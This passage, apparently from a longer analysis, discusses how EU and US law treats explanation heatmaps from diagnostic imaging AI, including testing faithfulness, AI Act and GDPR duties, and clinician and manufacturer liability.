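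A stricter law could require manufacturers to prove that their maps were faithful. Manufacturers and the regulator would then have to agree on a test, and the results can depend on details like the colour of the patch used to cover part of a scan. A regulator who wanted to know whether a network relied on monitor wires would learn more by requiring the manufacturer to erase the wires from a few hundred images and report how often the diagnosis changed.

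In *The Impact of Explainable Machine Learning on Innovation in Healthcare*, Dekker (2022) argues that regulators should replace vague demands for explainability with specific objectives. She thinks people mostly want to know how accurate a diagnostic tool is, whom its training data came from, and whether its accuracy differs between groups, such as people with different skin colours. She also cites a study by Jacobs and others in which clinicians choosing antidepressants followed wrong recommendations more often when the software listed the features behind them.

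Dekker also objects that a duty to disclose how a model works would destroy trade secrets and discourage developers. She accepts that a regulator could examine the model in confidence while deciding whether to approve it, which greatly weakens this objection. The Court of Justice chose a similar solution for disputes under the GDPR. In any case, heatmaps reveal so little about a model that protecting trade secrets is hardly a reason to oppose them.

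Courts do need evidence about individual cases. After a missed pneumonia, an expert would want the original image, the software version, the score, the threshold and a record of what appeared on the screen. With these and access to the software, the expert could rerun the case, changing one thing at a time. The saved heatmap would be useful mainly as a record of what the doctor saw, which may matter a great deal when the court judges her conduct.

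The table shows how the rules would apply to a commercial chest radiograph program such as Lunit INSIGHT CXR.

| Rule | Does it apply? | What would the heatmap contribute? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | From August 2028, with exceptions for older models | The manufacturer would have to describe it, but would still owe the accuracy figures |
| AI Act, Article 14 | From August 2028, with the same exceptions | It could count as an interpretation tool, but might add to automation bias |
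| AI Act, Article 86 | Normally not | Nothing, since the right covers the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
| GDPR right to information | Only if the software in effect makes the decision | Little, since it doesn't show what change would have altered the result |
| US independent-review test | The program can't pass, because it analyses images | Nothing |
| 2024 transparency principles | Yes, but they are voluntary | It might count as available logic, if it is faithful |
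| US rule on health records | Only if the program comes with certified record software | Nothing |

Doctors at the hospital where contours appear only above a score of 15% would benefit more from knowing how often a score just above 15% is right. Article 13 would at least give the hospital grounds to ask for the program's tested accuracy.

### Liability for following or overriding the software

None of these rules settles whether a clinician must compensate a harmed patient, which is mostly a matter of national law in Europe and state law in the United States. In general, a court asks whether the clinician took the care that a reasonably competent colleague would have taken in the same circumstances, and whether a lack of care caused the harm. A clinician isn't automatically negligent for following a wrong output or overriding a right one.

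If a flag is right half the time, a clinician who responds to it with low-risk antibiotics has made a reasonable decision, even if the patient turns out not to have the disease. If she goes straight to a risky operation, she will find that hard to defend, and a red patch in the right place on the heatmap won't help much. If she overrides the flag because the same shadow was there five years ago, she should record that reason, because another doctor can check it.

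Abgrall and colleagues ask how clinicians can take responsibility for decisions that depend on models they don't fully understand. Legally, clinicians must use these models competently, but they don't generally have to understand the calculations, just as they don't have to understand a scanner's electronics. A doctor who used software on a child when its instructions restricted it to adults would probably be in more trouble than one who ignored a heatmap. The instructions that Article 13 requires could therefore affect the doctor's liability as well as the manufacturer's duties.

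A saved heatmap could be used against a clinician in court whether she accepted or overrode the software's flag. If she accepted a wrong flag because the heatmap highlighted an opacity, the patient's expert could point out that the heatmap would have looked the same if the software had responded to a wire. If she overrode a correct flag, the patient's lawyer could show that the software had highlighted the exact location of the pneumonia. Fear of being sued for overriding a correct flag might make clinicians more willing to accept flags in general, but this is speculation, and courts have had few opportunities to decide such cases.

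The patient may also have a claim against the manufacturer. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product. (The Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.) A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. A patient could therefore win compensation without learning why the software gave its answer, but would still need to find out that software had played a part in the diagnosis. A heatmap in the hospital's files doesn't help with that unless someone shows it to the patient.
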